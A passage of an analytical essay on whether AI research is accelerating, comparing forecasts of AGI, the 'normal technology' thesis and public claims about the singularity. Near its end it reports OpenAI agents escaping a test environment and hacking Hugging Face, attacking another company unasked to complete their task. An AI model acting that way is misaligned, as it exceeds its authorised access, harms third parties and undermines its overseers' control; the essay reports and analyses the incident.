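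They can also help an agent before it fails. According to Gear Live (2026), OpenAI's September report, a predecessor to the November one, said that more than half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. METR found the same pattern at Anthropic, where AI sped up research mainly by assisting people, not by contributing on its own. Unaided success rates leave out much of this help, so they understate how useful agents are to a company full of experts.

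For the same reason, a doubled pace at Anthropic doesn't show that AI can do without those experts. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes how tasks that are hard to automate could slow progress as they take up more of researchers' time, which is the kind of bottleneck Thorstad had in mind. OpenAI expected overall progress to grow more slowly than agent use.

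### Why a doubled pace is not yet an explosion

If progress doubles in speed and stays there, ten years bring twenty years of progress at the old rate. If the speed doubles every year, four years bring thirty (2 + 4 + 8 + 16). A single doubling would be a great change in technology, but only the repeated doubling is an intelligence explosion. METR's figure of 1.9 compares one period with another, so by itself it can't distinguish a one-time speedup from a continuing one.

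The formula for research labour and computing power in the previous section shows that this number could mean very different futures. Suppose Anthropic's staff really are 12 times as productive, and labour is a poor substitute for computing power (ρ = −1). With fixed computing power, research goes about 1.85 times as fast, and doubling productivity again raises that only to 1.92, because the ceiling is 2. Now suppose staff are only 3.6 times as productive, but labour replaces computing power more easily (ρ = 0). Research again goes 1.9 times as fast, but doubling productivity again raises that to 2.7, and there is no ceiling.

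METR looked for such limits and saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It considered even faster acceleration a significant risk. This is the most important evidence for a continuing acceleration, but it is also among the hardest to assess. METR's understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, it was not confident in its final view, and Anthropic redacted the analysis.

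Faster research becomes an explosion only if the feedback is strong enough for what METR's *Notes* calls "self-sustaining acceleration", the subject of a July 2026 note by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham. That depends on how much each year's worth of progress, measured at the old rate, adds to the pace. If each addition is half the last, the pace levels off, like the shrinking gains in the previous section. But if the pace is now twice the old rate and each addition stays at 0.5, the pace grows exponentially and passes five times the old rate within two calendar years. To tell these cases apart, METR would have to measure the pace at least once more, and probably several times, after removing the effect of increased spending.

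Mowshowitz says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. He also cites Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Neither extrapolation is absurd, but both depend on the remaining work being as easy to automate as the work agents have already taken over. OpenAI's figures suggest the remaining work is harder, since agents do worst at some of the core engineering and people still supply most of the ideas.

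OpenAI's rules set the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement higher than a doubling. It requires either a superhuman AI research scientist or a pace of development at least five times that of 2024, sustained for several months.

### Forecasts of different things

Public forecasts of human-level AI span several decades, partly because they describe different events. The table includes forecasts from AI Futures, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*; the forecasting site Metaculus; the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and forecasters with good records; and AI Impacts, which surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. It also includes a simple model that Kwa described in METR's *Notes*.

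| Forecast | What has to happen | Middle estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures, April 2026 | AI replaces all the programmers at a leading AI company | About 2028 to 2030 |
| Kwa, February 2026 | AI automates 99 per cent of AI research and development | About 2032 |
| Metaculus, July 2026, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a typed Turing test, two exams and a video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026, "general AI" | One system passes a two-hour Turing test, answers expert questions, writes programs and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
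| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI outperforms a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 for experts, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, late 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |

The first and fifth rows could both be true, because programming is one occupation and the institute's definition covers every mainly non-physical one, including therapy and diplomacy. But if AI Futures is right that automated programmers would soon lead to superintelligence, the two milestones should not be twenty years apart. The disagreement is therefore about how much AI would speed up its own development and how far skill in AI research carries over to other work.

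Answers to the AI Impacts survey also depended heavily on wording. Respondents gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but for every *occupation* the date was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view, and that neither date deserves much weight.

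Sceptics often cite a 2025 survey of 475 people, mostly academics, by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. In it, 76 per cent of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The question was about a method, so someone who expected a new idea to produce AGI in 2030 could have agreed with the majority. It is also unclear which later developments count as "current approaches". Agents that train on checkable tasks and keep notes between sessions use transformers, but companies have done much more than make the 2025 models bigger. The survey is good evidence that many researchers expected AGI to need new ideas, but weak evidence about how soon anyone will have them.

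### How the forecasters have done

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people how likely it was that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, who have outstanding records on other questions, gave 2.3 per cent on average, and AI experts gave 8.6 per cent. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard.

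One improbable result could be chance, but the same tournament had three other questions about AI benchmarks. Across all four, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 per cent to what actually happened, compared with 24.6 per cent for the experts. Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters did worse despite having the best general forecasting records. This doesn't show that either group's AGI forecasts are too late by the same margin, because models can improve much faster on benchmarks than at real work.

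People who follow AI closely have made the same kind of mistake more recently. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In 2025, OpenAI set a target of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It met the target, although it wrote the definition itself and the intern often needed help. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

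*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, made unusually specific predictions that ended in superintelligence by late 2027. When its authors graded their forecasts for 2025, they found that measurable progress had gone at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. If that continued, events that the scenario placed in late 2027 would happen around the spring of 2029. Mowshowitz thinks that METR's result puts AI's effect on research several months ahead of the scenario. Naam calculates that the real research tasks agents can reliably complete are less than a hundredth as long as the scenario estimates, though he acknowledges that its authors expected some gap between benchmarks and real work.

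These grades conflict less than they seem to, because *AI 2027* predicted three things together: agents would handle ever longer tasks alone, companies would do AI research faster, and the faster research would produce still better agents. Research at Anthropic seems to have sped up while people still did much of the work that the scenario assigned to AI. *AI 2027* may have been nearly right about the speed of research in 2026, but partly for the wrong reason. If so, its forecast for 2027 depends on agents becoming reliable much faster than OpenAI's figures show.

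## The argument that AI will change society slowly

AI research could speed up without hospitals, courts and factories changing at anything like the same pace. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for expecting this in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet were, since both transformed society over decades and remained tools under human control. Their argument about speed has three premises and a conclusion:

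1. AI changes society when people use it, not when a laboratory develops it.
2. Before a new capability can have large effects, someone has to turn it into products, people have to start using them, and organisations have to rebuild their work around them.
3. These later stages move at the speed of organisations, laws and safety testing, and a more capable model does little to speed them up.
4. So even a sudden leap in capability will take decades to transform society.

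Few people would dispute the first two premises. Most of the disagreement is about the third.

### Why the later stages are slow

Safety is one reason to expect AI to change society slowly. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions relied partly on treatment that had already begun. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to test new systems slowly.

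Products also have to learn from the real world. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar feedback loop, but this took over two decades because each version had to be fairly safe before it could collect data for the next. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra adds that people may not want to be test subjects for a system that still has bugs.

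Another obstacle is reliability. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a conference speech, Narayanan says that an agent with 70 per cent accuracy might always succeed at 70 per cent of tasks, so a company can give it those. Or it might fail unpredictably 30 per cent of the time on every task, so someone has to check all its work. His team found that agents' accuracy had risen sharply over about two years, while their reliability had improved by only five or ten percentage points.

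Some of these obstacles delay adoption by years rather than decades. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, medical AI that matches human accuracy in research often needs another three to five years for approval, integration and training. Coding assistants became widespread among programmers within one to four years. The estimate of decades depends on the last stage, in which organisations reorganise how they work. Narayanan says this has hardly begun, even in software.

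### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue for measuring power, the ability to change one's environment, rather than intelligence, because power is what matters for society. People get most of their power from knowledge and tools. A visitor from the ancient world would find us superintelligent, though our brains are much the same as theirs. In their view, AI is another tool, so better AI makes people more capable too, and the relevant comparison is between AI alone and people using AI. They add that chance limits how well anyone can do many tasks, and that trained people are already near that limit. For example, they predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform teams of trained forecasters at predicting elections.

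The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that this comparison is true by definition, because every improvement in AI also counts as an improvement for the person using it. In chess, a person working with a computer could once beat a computer alone, but by about 2013 the person had nothing useful to add. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that chess is unusual because it rewards fast calculation. But oliviahelens points out that people were not held back by speed in predicting the shapes of proteins, where DeepMind's AlphaFold went far beyond them.

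The distinction between intelligence and power is still useful, because a brilliant system with no money, equipment or permission to act can't do much. People could limit AI by withholding these, but they may not, since a company can supply all three.

### What the later essays conceded

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which explains that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. Some readers had become more sympathetic to the thesis because GPT-5 disappointed them, but the guide says they had misunderstood the thesis. It predicts slow effects even if capabilities improve rapidly, so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about it. Most of the results in the previous sections therefore don't count against it, but the evidence for it has to come from adoption and the economy.

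The guide concedes that diffusion has probably become slightly faster because new capabilities now reach hundreds of millions of users at once. It also acknowledges in a footnote that its whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

By July 2026 this second concession had become part of the main argument. In his speech, Narayanan said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He also agreed that AGI has arrived in one sense, since existing models could transform the economy over a couple of decades even if they never improved. Yet he denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. These statements are consistent if he thinks self-improvement is the most likely way for the thesis to fail, but still unlikely.

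### Forty years of electric motors

The main historical evidence comes from the economist Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. The machines had to stand near the shafts, which kept turning even when only a few machines were in use.

The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s. Buteau, in *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, summarises David's finding that in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, and only 3 per cent of homes had electric light. Electricity took roughly forty years from the start of the electrical age to supply half of factory power.

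Many owners had begun by replacing the steam engine with a large electric motor and keeping the shafts, which saved them little. Newport notes in *On the Dynamo and Email* that a better design was to put a small motor on each machine, so that owners could arrange the machines in the order of the work. This required different ways of training and managing workers, and often new buildings. Productivity growth in manufacturing rose by about five percentage points in the 1920s, and David linked this rise to the smaller motors.

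Other technologies also took time to bring gains. IMF (2025) cites the historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that Britain's gains from steam came only after 1830. DeLong's *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology* notes that computers brought their long-promised surge in productivity only in the late 1990s.

Whether AI will take as long depends on which causes of delay it shares with electricity.

| Cause of delay | Electrification | AI |
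|---|---|---|
| New equipment | Utilities had to build power stations and lines | Much weaker for users, who mostly have the devices already |
| Old investments | Steam-powered factories still made money, so owners kept them | Weaker for software, but similar for warehouses and hospitals |
| Finding a better design | Owners experimented for decades | Weaker if AI can do much of the design and testing |
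| Unwritten knowledge | Managers and workers had to learn on the job | Similar, unless AI systems can learn on the job too |
| Permission and trust | New labour laws and working practices | Similar or stronger in medicine, law and transport |

Whether people already own the equipment a technology needs makes a large difference to how quickly they can adopt it. Anthropic (2025) notes that electricity took over 30 years to spread from American cities to farm households. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) points out that students can start using AI on devices they already own, often for free.

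The third and fourth rows are more contentious. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the view that advanced AI could adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve its own deployment problems. For example, an AI agent might read an insurer's old software, write a replacement and teach the staff to use it, whereas people had to redesign factories for electric motors. If so, the precedent is much weaker for work that people do mainly on computers.

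The argument is stronger where the delay comes from waiting for results. Suppose a hospital needs six months to replace its software, a year to retrain its staff and four years to show that a new treatment is safe. If AI made the first two steps instantaneous, the change would take four years instead of five and a half. AI might design a better trial, but it would still have to wait four years to find out how many patients survive that long.

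New companies may not have to reorganise at all. An insurer built around AI agents from the start has no old processes to replace, and could take customers from insurers that do. It would still need a licence, capital and people willing to trust it with their claims. The history of electricity therefore gives good reason to expect delays, but not to expect them to last forty years.

### How many people use AI, and how much

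In his slides on the thesis, Narayanan matches each stage to a different kind of evidence. Benchmarks measure models, trials with real users measure products, surveys measure early adoption, and economic statistics measure the reorganisation of work.

Surveys show rapid adoption of AI, though how rapid depends on whether they measure the number of users or the hours of use. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a national survey in which 39.4 per cent of American adults under 65 had used generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's release, nearly double the share who had adopted personal computers after three years. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that these people used AI for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours, and that a personal computer was expensive while a chatbot can be free. Measured by hours of use, AI may have spread more slowly than the personal computer did.

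According to Anthropic, 40 per cent of American employees used AI at work in 2025, twice the share in 2023. But in a Pew survey from late 2025, only 21 per cent of workers said that they did at least some of their work with AI, up from 16 per cent a year earlier. The wording may explain much of the gap, since someone who occasionally asks a chatbot a question at work could say that they use AI at work but not that they do some of their work with it.

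Asking people only whether they use AI can also hide what they use it for. The guide discusses an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors said they used AI, for tasks that included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 per cent reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. Counting all the doctors who use AI is more like counting factories with an electric lamp in the office than measuring how much machinery ran on electricity. The guide adds that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1 per cent of its users chose them on any given day, though their use rose sharply once GPT-5 began selecting the model automatically.

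### Effects on growth and jobs

Evidence about economic outcomes fits the slow view better. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) observed in May that three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, economic growth was average and unemployment was still under 5 per cent.

In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that machines would do better within five years. Thompson reports that radiologists' employment and wages are still rising, and Narayanan says they have adopted AI enthusiastically. Employment can rise even when AI is useful, because demand for a task can grow when it becomes faster and cheaper.

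A large gain on one task can become a small gain in a whole job. In his speech, Narayanan divides a software engineer's job into deciding what to build, writing the code and delivering a product that someone can answer for. He says that writing code was only about a third of the work. If AI makes that third three times as fast, the whole job becomes about 1.3 times as fast, and even instantaneous coding would make it only 1.5 times as fast. Narayanan says that AI isn't speeding up the other two parts. If it did, the whole job could speed up by more than 1.5 times.

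AI companies' revenue is the best evidence against this argument. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from about $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025. Customers don't usually spend this much on something they find useless, although some of the money may pay for experiments they later abandon.

The 2025 revenue figure is still only about 0.02 per cent of world output. But if it tripled every year, it would exceed 1 per cent of today's output within four years, and it would be hard to argue that AI was spreading slowly. Revenue growth over the next few years is therefore a better test of the thesis than another benchmark.

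Average growth figures can't yet show how quickly AI will change society, because a transformative technology and a disappointing one may look alike in the early years. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* explains that a new technology can even seem to hurt productivity at first, while firms invest in it and learn how to use it.

### A forecast of 0.66 per cent

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu forecast that AI would raise total productivity in the United States by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years. He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI would affect, about 4.6 per cent, by the average cost saving on those tasks, about 14.4 per cent.

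Economists now tend to treat Acemoglu's figure as the low end of a range. Also in 2024, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same method with different inputs and got a median of 0.68 percentage points per *year*, about ten times as much. Acemoglu based his estimate of savings on experiments with early chatbots, before companies had capable coding agents, and both of his numbers can rise as models improve.

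Acemoglu's forecast also leaves out the effects of faster research. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with three inventions. The light bulb made people more productive, but growth returned to its old rate once everyone had one. The dynamo and the microscope had longer-lasting effects, because the dynamo led to many further inventions and the microscope improved research. Acemoglu's forecast treats AI like the light bulb. If AI is more like the microscope, the forecast could be right about existing tasks and still leave out most of the gain.

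### Laboratories don't have to wait

The case for slow diffusion is weakest inside the AI laboratories, where staff are experts who build their own tools, work mostly on computers, and don't need a regulator's approval for each experiment. Thompson says the case for "normal" fits much of the evidence well, but presents recursive self-improvement as the main way it could fail. That process needs only one company to adopt AI thoroughly, and METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled suggests that something like it may have begun.

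Narayanan answers that a better model would still face obstacles outside the laboratory. Medical treatments, for example, often need trials that involve thousands of people and last 10 to 15 years. This is a good reply to anyone who expects self-improving AI to cure cancer within months. It is less convincing for software or mathematics, where people can check and use many results without a long trial.

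The argument also applies less to harms than to benefits. A hospital may take five years to approve an AI system, but a criminal who uses one to break into the hospital's computers doesn't need approval. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that defenders can use AI too, but those defenders may work for the slow-moving organisations that their thesis describes.

### Is "normal" the right word?

Some critics accept much of the timetable but reject the label "normal technology". oliviahelens thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are "probably closer to right than wrong" about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. But slow adoption reflects how institutions work, and doesn't show what kind of technology AI is. Earlier technologies helped people act on their decisions, while AI may increasingly make the decisions, so a slow transformation could still be unlike any before it.

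This objection has some force because Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to become far more advanced. In his slides, Narayanan predicts "a near-total redefinition of work", in which most tasks consist of specifying what AI should do and controlling it. He compares the worker of the future to a crane operator, who leaves the lifting to the machine but decides where the load goes. The comparison holds only while people keep making that decision, and make it well enough for their involvement to help.

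Narayanan doesn't claim that this is guaranteed. He thinks it would already be dystopian for AI systems to own and run companies, and that preventing it will take policy and politics. The guide likewise calls the thesis "as much a prescription as a prediction". People may well follow the prescription, but since electric motors could never have run companies, the history of electricity gives little evidence that they will.

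## How scepticism is argued in the public debate

"Singularity" causes even more confusion than "normal". In an interview released by the podcast *Relentless* on 25 July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "We're now, like, in the singularity." ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) explained this as meaning that AI could now improve itself and might be difficult to control, but the reporter supplied that definition. Elon Musk had announced the singularity on X a few weeks earlier, according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, and in May Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said humanity was in its "foothills". Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, complained that none of the executives had defined the word.

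| Speaker | Position | What "singularity" seems to mean |
|---|---|---|
| Altman | It has begun | Exponential progress with no single tipping point |
| Musk | It has arrived | Unstated |
| Hassabis | It is close | A change far bigger than the Industrial Revolution |
| Marcus | Not here, and not this decade | Several meanings, including Good's machine that outdoes everyone at everything |
| Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter | The question makes no sense | Machines overtaking people on a single scale of intelligence |
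| Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia | Made up | Science fiction, including conscious machines |
| Nick Bostrom | We may not notice when it begins | A point of no return |

### Talking past one another

Altman and Marcus could both be right. Marcus tested whether Good's machine exists by using ten tasks from a bet he had made 18 months earlier with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. The tasks include writing books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, and by Marcus's count AI could do at most two of them. That is good evidence that the machine doesn't exist, but Altman's remark doesn't require it to exist yet.

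Altman also uses "singularity" in a milder sense than usual. In The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*, he says the curve "can go one way or another" and society has to choose between AI authoritarianism and liberty. If people can still make that choice, the change isn't yet too fast for them to steer.

Marcus argues that nobody has lost control, because people can still switch AI off. That month OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but Marcus points out that a person had launched the test without the ordinary safeguards. He adds that greed is the main thing stopping people from switching AI off. This concession weakens his case, because a company that could switch off its AI, but won't because its rivals would overtake it, has less control than its ability to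 do so implies.

Riemer and Peter, the Sydney researchers who called generative models "style engines", say that there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing". This is a good answer to the claim that machines have overtaken us in general. It doesn't address the claim that AI is speeding up AI research, which doesn't depend on ranking humans and machines on a single scale.

The Week presents Huang as one of the sceptics who responded to these claims, but he spoke before they were made. *黄仁勋再批AI已拥有自主意识论* (宪瑞, 2026) reported his comments on 24 July, the day before the podcast came out. In them, Huang said the idea that AI had become conscious was made up, but someone could agree with him and still expect an intelligence explosion.

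Bostrom compared the singularity to falling into a black hole, where everything seems normal as you cross the point of no return. If he is right, Marcus can't refute Altman's claim by observing that employers are rehiring staff, and Altman can't support it by describing how the moment feels. But nobody has a formula for locating AI's point of no return, as physicists do for a black hole's.

The same thing happened with "AGI" in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The company's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed people to "the AGI era". Nvidia's Jensen Huang wrote that "AGI has arrived" and, as quoted in The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI*, ended his post by saying that 400,000 more processors were coming online. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* notes that Huang had recently called the term effectively meaningless.

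Within ten days, Huang was saying that superintelligence had already arrived in particular fields, such as protein prediction (林, 2026, *黄仁勋播客现场突然接到特朗普电话，怒斥AI末日论纯属瞎编*). By that standard, Deep Blue was superintelligent at chess in 1997. Huang also called recursive self-improvement a glamorous name for ordinary engineering methods, such as training on synthetic data. He may be right, but ordinary engineering can still accelerate.

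### "Nobody can define it"

In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) make the best case that the term "AGI" is too vague to be useful. They contrast OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI by performance at valuable work, with a leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, which defined it as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit. A system could meet only one of these definitions. It might make $100 billion in profit from advertising but do few jobs well, or do most jobs well but make almost no profit because of competition.

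This shows that "AGI by 2028" isn't yet a forecast, because a speaker who can choose the definition afterwards can't be wrong. The vagueness also has practical effects. Hanna and Bender say promises of AGI helped motivate the Stargate data-centre project and a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws.

The vagueness of a word like "superintelligence" doesn't show that nothing important is coming. Even if the word picks out no particular technology, a system that meets one of its definitions might be close. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* is sceptical of superintelligence because nobody has settled whether intelligence means speed, recall, reasoning or judgement. But development can reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold, five times the pace of 2024, without anyone settling that question.

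The psychologist Steven Pinker raises a deeper objection, that intelligence isn't a quantity we can extrapolate from animals to people to machines. The blogger Scott Alexander answers in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, and GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, so at some point the models will surpass us. Alexander is right that we can rank two systems when one is better at nearly everything. But a series can keep rising without ever reaching a given level, and models and people are harder to rank because each is better at some things.

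### "It's only statistics"

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. Much of the paper covers practical problems such as the energy models use, the prejudices in their training text and the danger that readers will trust fluent nonsense. These warnings don't depend on any limit to what the models can do.

Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull claimed in the *New York Times* in 2023 that languages no human could acquire are as easy for systems like ChatGPT to learn as human languages. Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training small GPT-2 models on English and on artificial versions of it, some with shuffled words and some with rules that depended on counting words. The models learned ordinary English more easily. Later studies of other languages found a less clear difference between real and artificial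 versions, so the question remains open.

Even if Chomsky and his co-authors were right about this, it would be evidence about whether models learn as people do. People often use such evidence to argue that the models can't be generally intelligent or speed up research, which are different claims. The essay also said that the models' deepest flaw was an inability to say what could not be the case. Claude has since helped to prove a statement of that kind, that the zeta function has no zeros in certain places.

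In *Screaming in a windowless van*, Brown calls the transformer a "statistical trick", but he also passes on a better argument from someone who has worked on AI, which identifies a limit and gives a reason for it. According to this argument, reinforcement learning needs more data as the world it operates in gets bigger, so it has worked only in constrained settings such as simple video games. Developers have partly got around this limit by starting with a model that has already learned from text. This model tries sensible steps fairly often from the beginning, so it needs far fewer attempts than one that starts from nothing. Training still requires a way to check whether an attempt succeeded, which many real tasks don't provide.

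### "It's about to hit a wall"

In March 2022 Marcus published the article "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". R&D World reports he still defends its argument. He says scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, data and computing power, are only observations, like Moore's law, and that Moore's law ran out.

One such law, which OpenAI researchers published in 2020, relates the training penalty L to the computing power C:

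$$L\propto C^{-0.05}$$

Ten times the computing power reduces the penalty by about 11 per cent, and halving the penalty requires about a million times as much. Diminishing returns were therefore part of the scaling laws from the start. Optimists were assuming that small reductions in the penalty would continue to bring large improvements on useful tasks, but that doesn't follow from the equation.

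Marcus cites two disappointing models from 2025, Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5. He had predicted that GPT-5 would be underwhelming, and many users agreed when it came out. But "deep learning is hitting a wall" could mean either that training bigger models on more text will bring smaller gains or that AI will stop improving. The first claim has some support, since companies came to rely much more on rewarding correct answers and on longer chains of thought. The second was wrong, as Astra's gains on ARC-AGI-3 show.

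Some recent successes combine neural networks with symbolic tools such as Lean, and Marcus had long recommended such hybrids. That supports his view of how AI should be built, but it doesn't make the headline accurate as a forecast of what AI would be able to do.

Predictions that AI will hit a wall usually lack a measure, a level and a date. Without them, every disappointing model counts as confirmation, and no impressive model can prove the prediction wrong. A sceptic could predict, for example, that before 2029 no agent will complete 80 per cent of OpenAI's two-hour research tasks without help. Naam estimates that agents now manage tasks of about 16 minutes at that success rate, so this forecast could turn out right or wrong.

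### "They only say it for the money"

Hanna and Bender suggest that whenever people talk about the promise or threat of AGI, we should ask which social or political problems they want to cover up. Others focus on ideology. Will Douglas Heaven, in *MIT Technology Review* (2025), compared belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory whose followers set a new date whenever a deadline passes. Salvaggio, in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (2025), likened a conference on AGI's dangers to a church service for someone else's faith.

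Mint's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI is now at 'singularity' stage* points out that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public when Altman made his remark. If he would have made it whether or not it was true, it is not evidence either way, and the claim is as likely as it was before he spoke.

The more we have to rely on a speaker's word, the more their motives matter. They matter very little for the Riemann proof, because several independent programs checked it. They matter more for Anthropic's account of who had the ideas, and for the evidence of acceleration that the company removed from METR's public report.

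Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, reports that Huang put the chance of an AI doomsday at zero and suspected the motives of people who warn about one. 宪瑞 thinks Huang plays down the danger because regulation would hurt chip sales, while the companies that build models exaggerate it to look like the only people who can control it. Either explanation may be true, but if self-interest explains boasts, warnings and reassurances equally well, it can't help us decide which of them to believe.

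Critics have interests too. Hanna and Bender end their article by recommending their own book, *The AI Con*. Marcus built an AI company and sold it to Uber, and he has staked much of his reputation on the limits of language models. Alexander helped write *AI 2027*. These interests are tiny compared with OpenAI's or Nvidia's, but people can find it very hard to give up a view they are known for, even if nobody pays them to hold it.

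Critics sometimes assert motives without evidence. Monroe (2026), for example, says in *The AGI Inquisition* that corporations have "surely" orchestrated some of the online attacks on AI's critics. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* complains more convincingly that journalists treat anyone who builds AI as an authority on humanity's future. Knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone an expert on how governments or economies will respond. But the article then says that the real counter-argument is about the framing, not the probabilities. If a researcher estimates a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, someone eventually has to say whether that number is too high.

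### "Extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence"

Thorstad argued that the singularity hypothesis starts with a very low probability and so needs strong evidence. If you give a claim one chance in a thousand, then to reach even odds you need evidence that is about a thousand times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. This is a sound reason to doubt a prediction that the largest transformation in human history will happen within a few years.

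Sceptics cause a problem when they don't say what evidence would be enough, because they can then ask for more whenever some arrives. In January 2026, it would have been extraordinary to claim that AI would help prove the Riemann hypothesis before the end of the year. The evidence was also extraordinary, and the maintainers of the proof assistant Lean accepted the proof within a day because everyone already agreed on how to check one. Claims about acceleration need a similarly agreed way to check the evidence.

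Flat denials also need evidence. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, says that Anthropic and OpenAI are unable to create superintelligent AI. That claim covers everything two well-funded companies might try, and it is much stronger than doubting that they will succeed soon.

People often call an idea science fiction as a quick way of saying that it is extraordinary. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* says that runaway superintelligence is familiar because it is a persistent science fiction trope. This is a good reason to distrust how vivid the idea seems, but ideas from fiction can come true. Jules Verne wrote about a journey to the Moon in 1865, about a century before people made one. The article also suggests that the claim sounds much more plausible when "destroy humanity" is replaced with "save humanity". This may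 make a good outcome seem likelier than a bad one, but a system that could save humanity would have to be extremely powerful, which is much of what the sceptic wanted to deny.

### What proponents get wrong

People who expect rapid progress often extend a trend without saying how uncertain it is. METR's time horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019, but every three to four months since 2024. Going from 16 hours in the spring of 2026 to a working year of 2,000 hours would take about seven doublings, which would be complete in 2028 at the faster rate and in 2030 at the slower one. The choice of year from which to measure the trend alone moves the forecast by about two years. It is also uncertain whether the trend will continue and whether it applies to real work.

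Altman's June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* predicted that AI would produce novel insights by 2026 and said that robots that could do tasks in the real world might arrive in 2027. The first prediction has held up well, at least in mathematics. But he gave no probability for either, so it is hard to say how much credit he deserves, or how wrong he will have been if the robots are late.

Proponents and journalists also describe machines in language that suggests human motives. The Week said that the agent that hacked Hugging Face "went rogue", and Riemer and Peter object that such language makes a security failure sound like an awakening. They are right that nothing in OpenAI's account suggests a wish for freedom, since the agents were looking for material that would help them complete their test. But calling the incident a security failure omits that they pursued that goal by attacking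 another company, which nobody had told or authorised them to do.

The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* criticises Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would kill everyone. It says such writers used to predict machines with malign intentions and now insist that it doesn't matter whether machines have intentions at all. Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss the question of whether the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win as a question about what the word means. The essay replies that the answer affects what we should predict. It doesn't affect predictions in chess, because Stockfish plays the same moves either way. It might affect them elsewhere, but a critic who makes this argument should say which behaviour would be different.

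### Who moved the goalposts?

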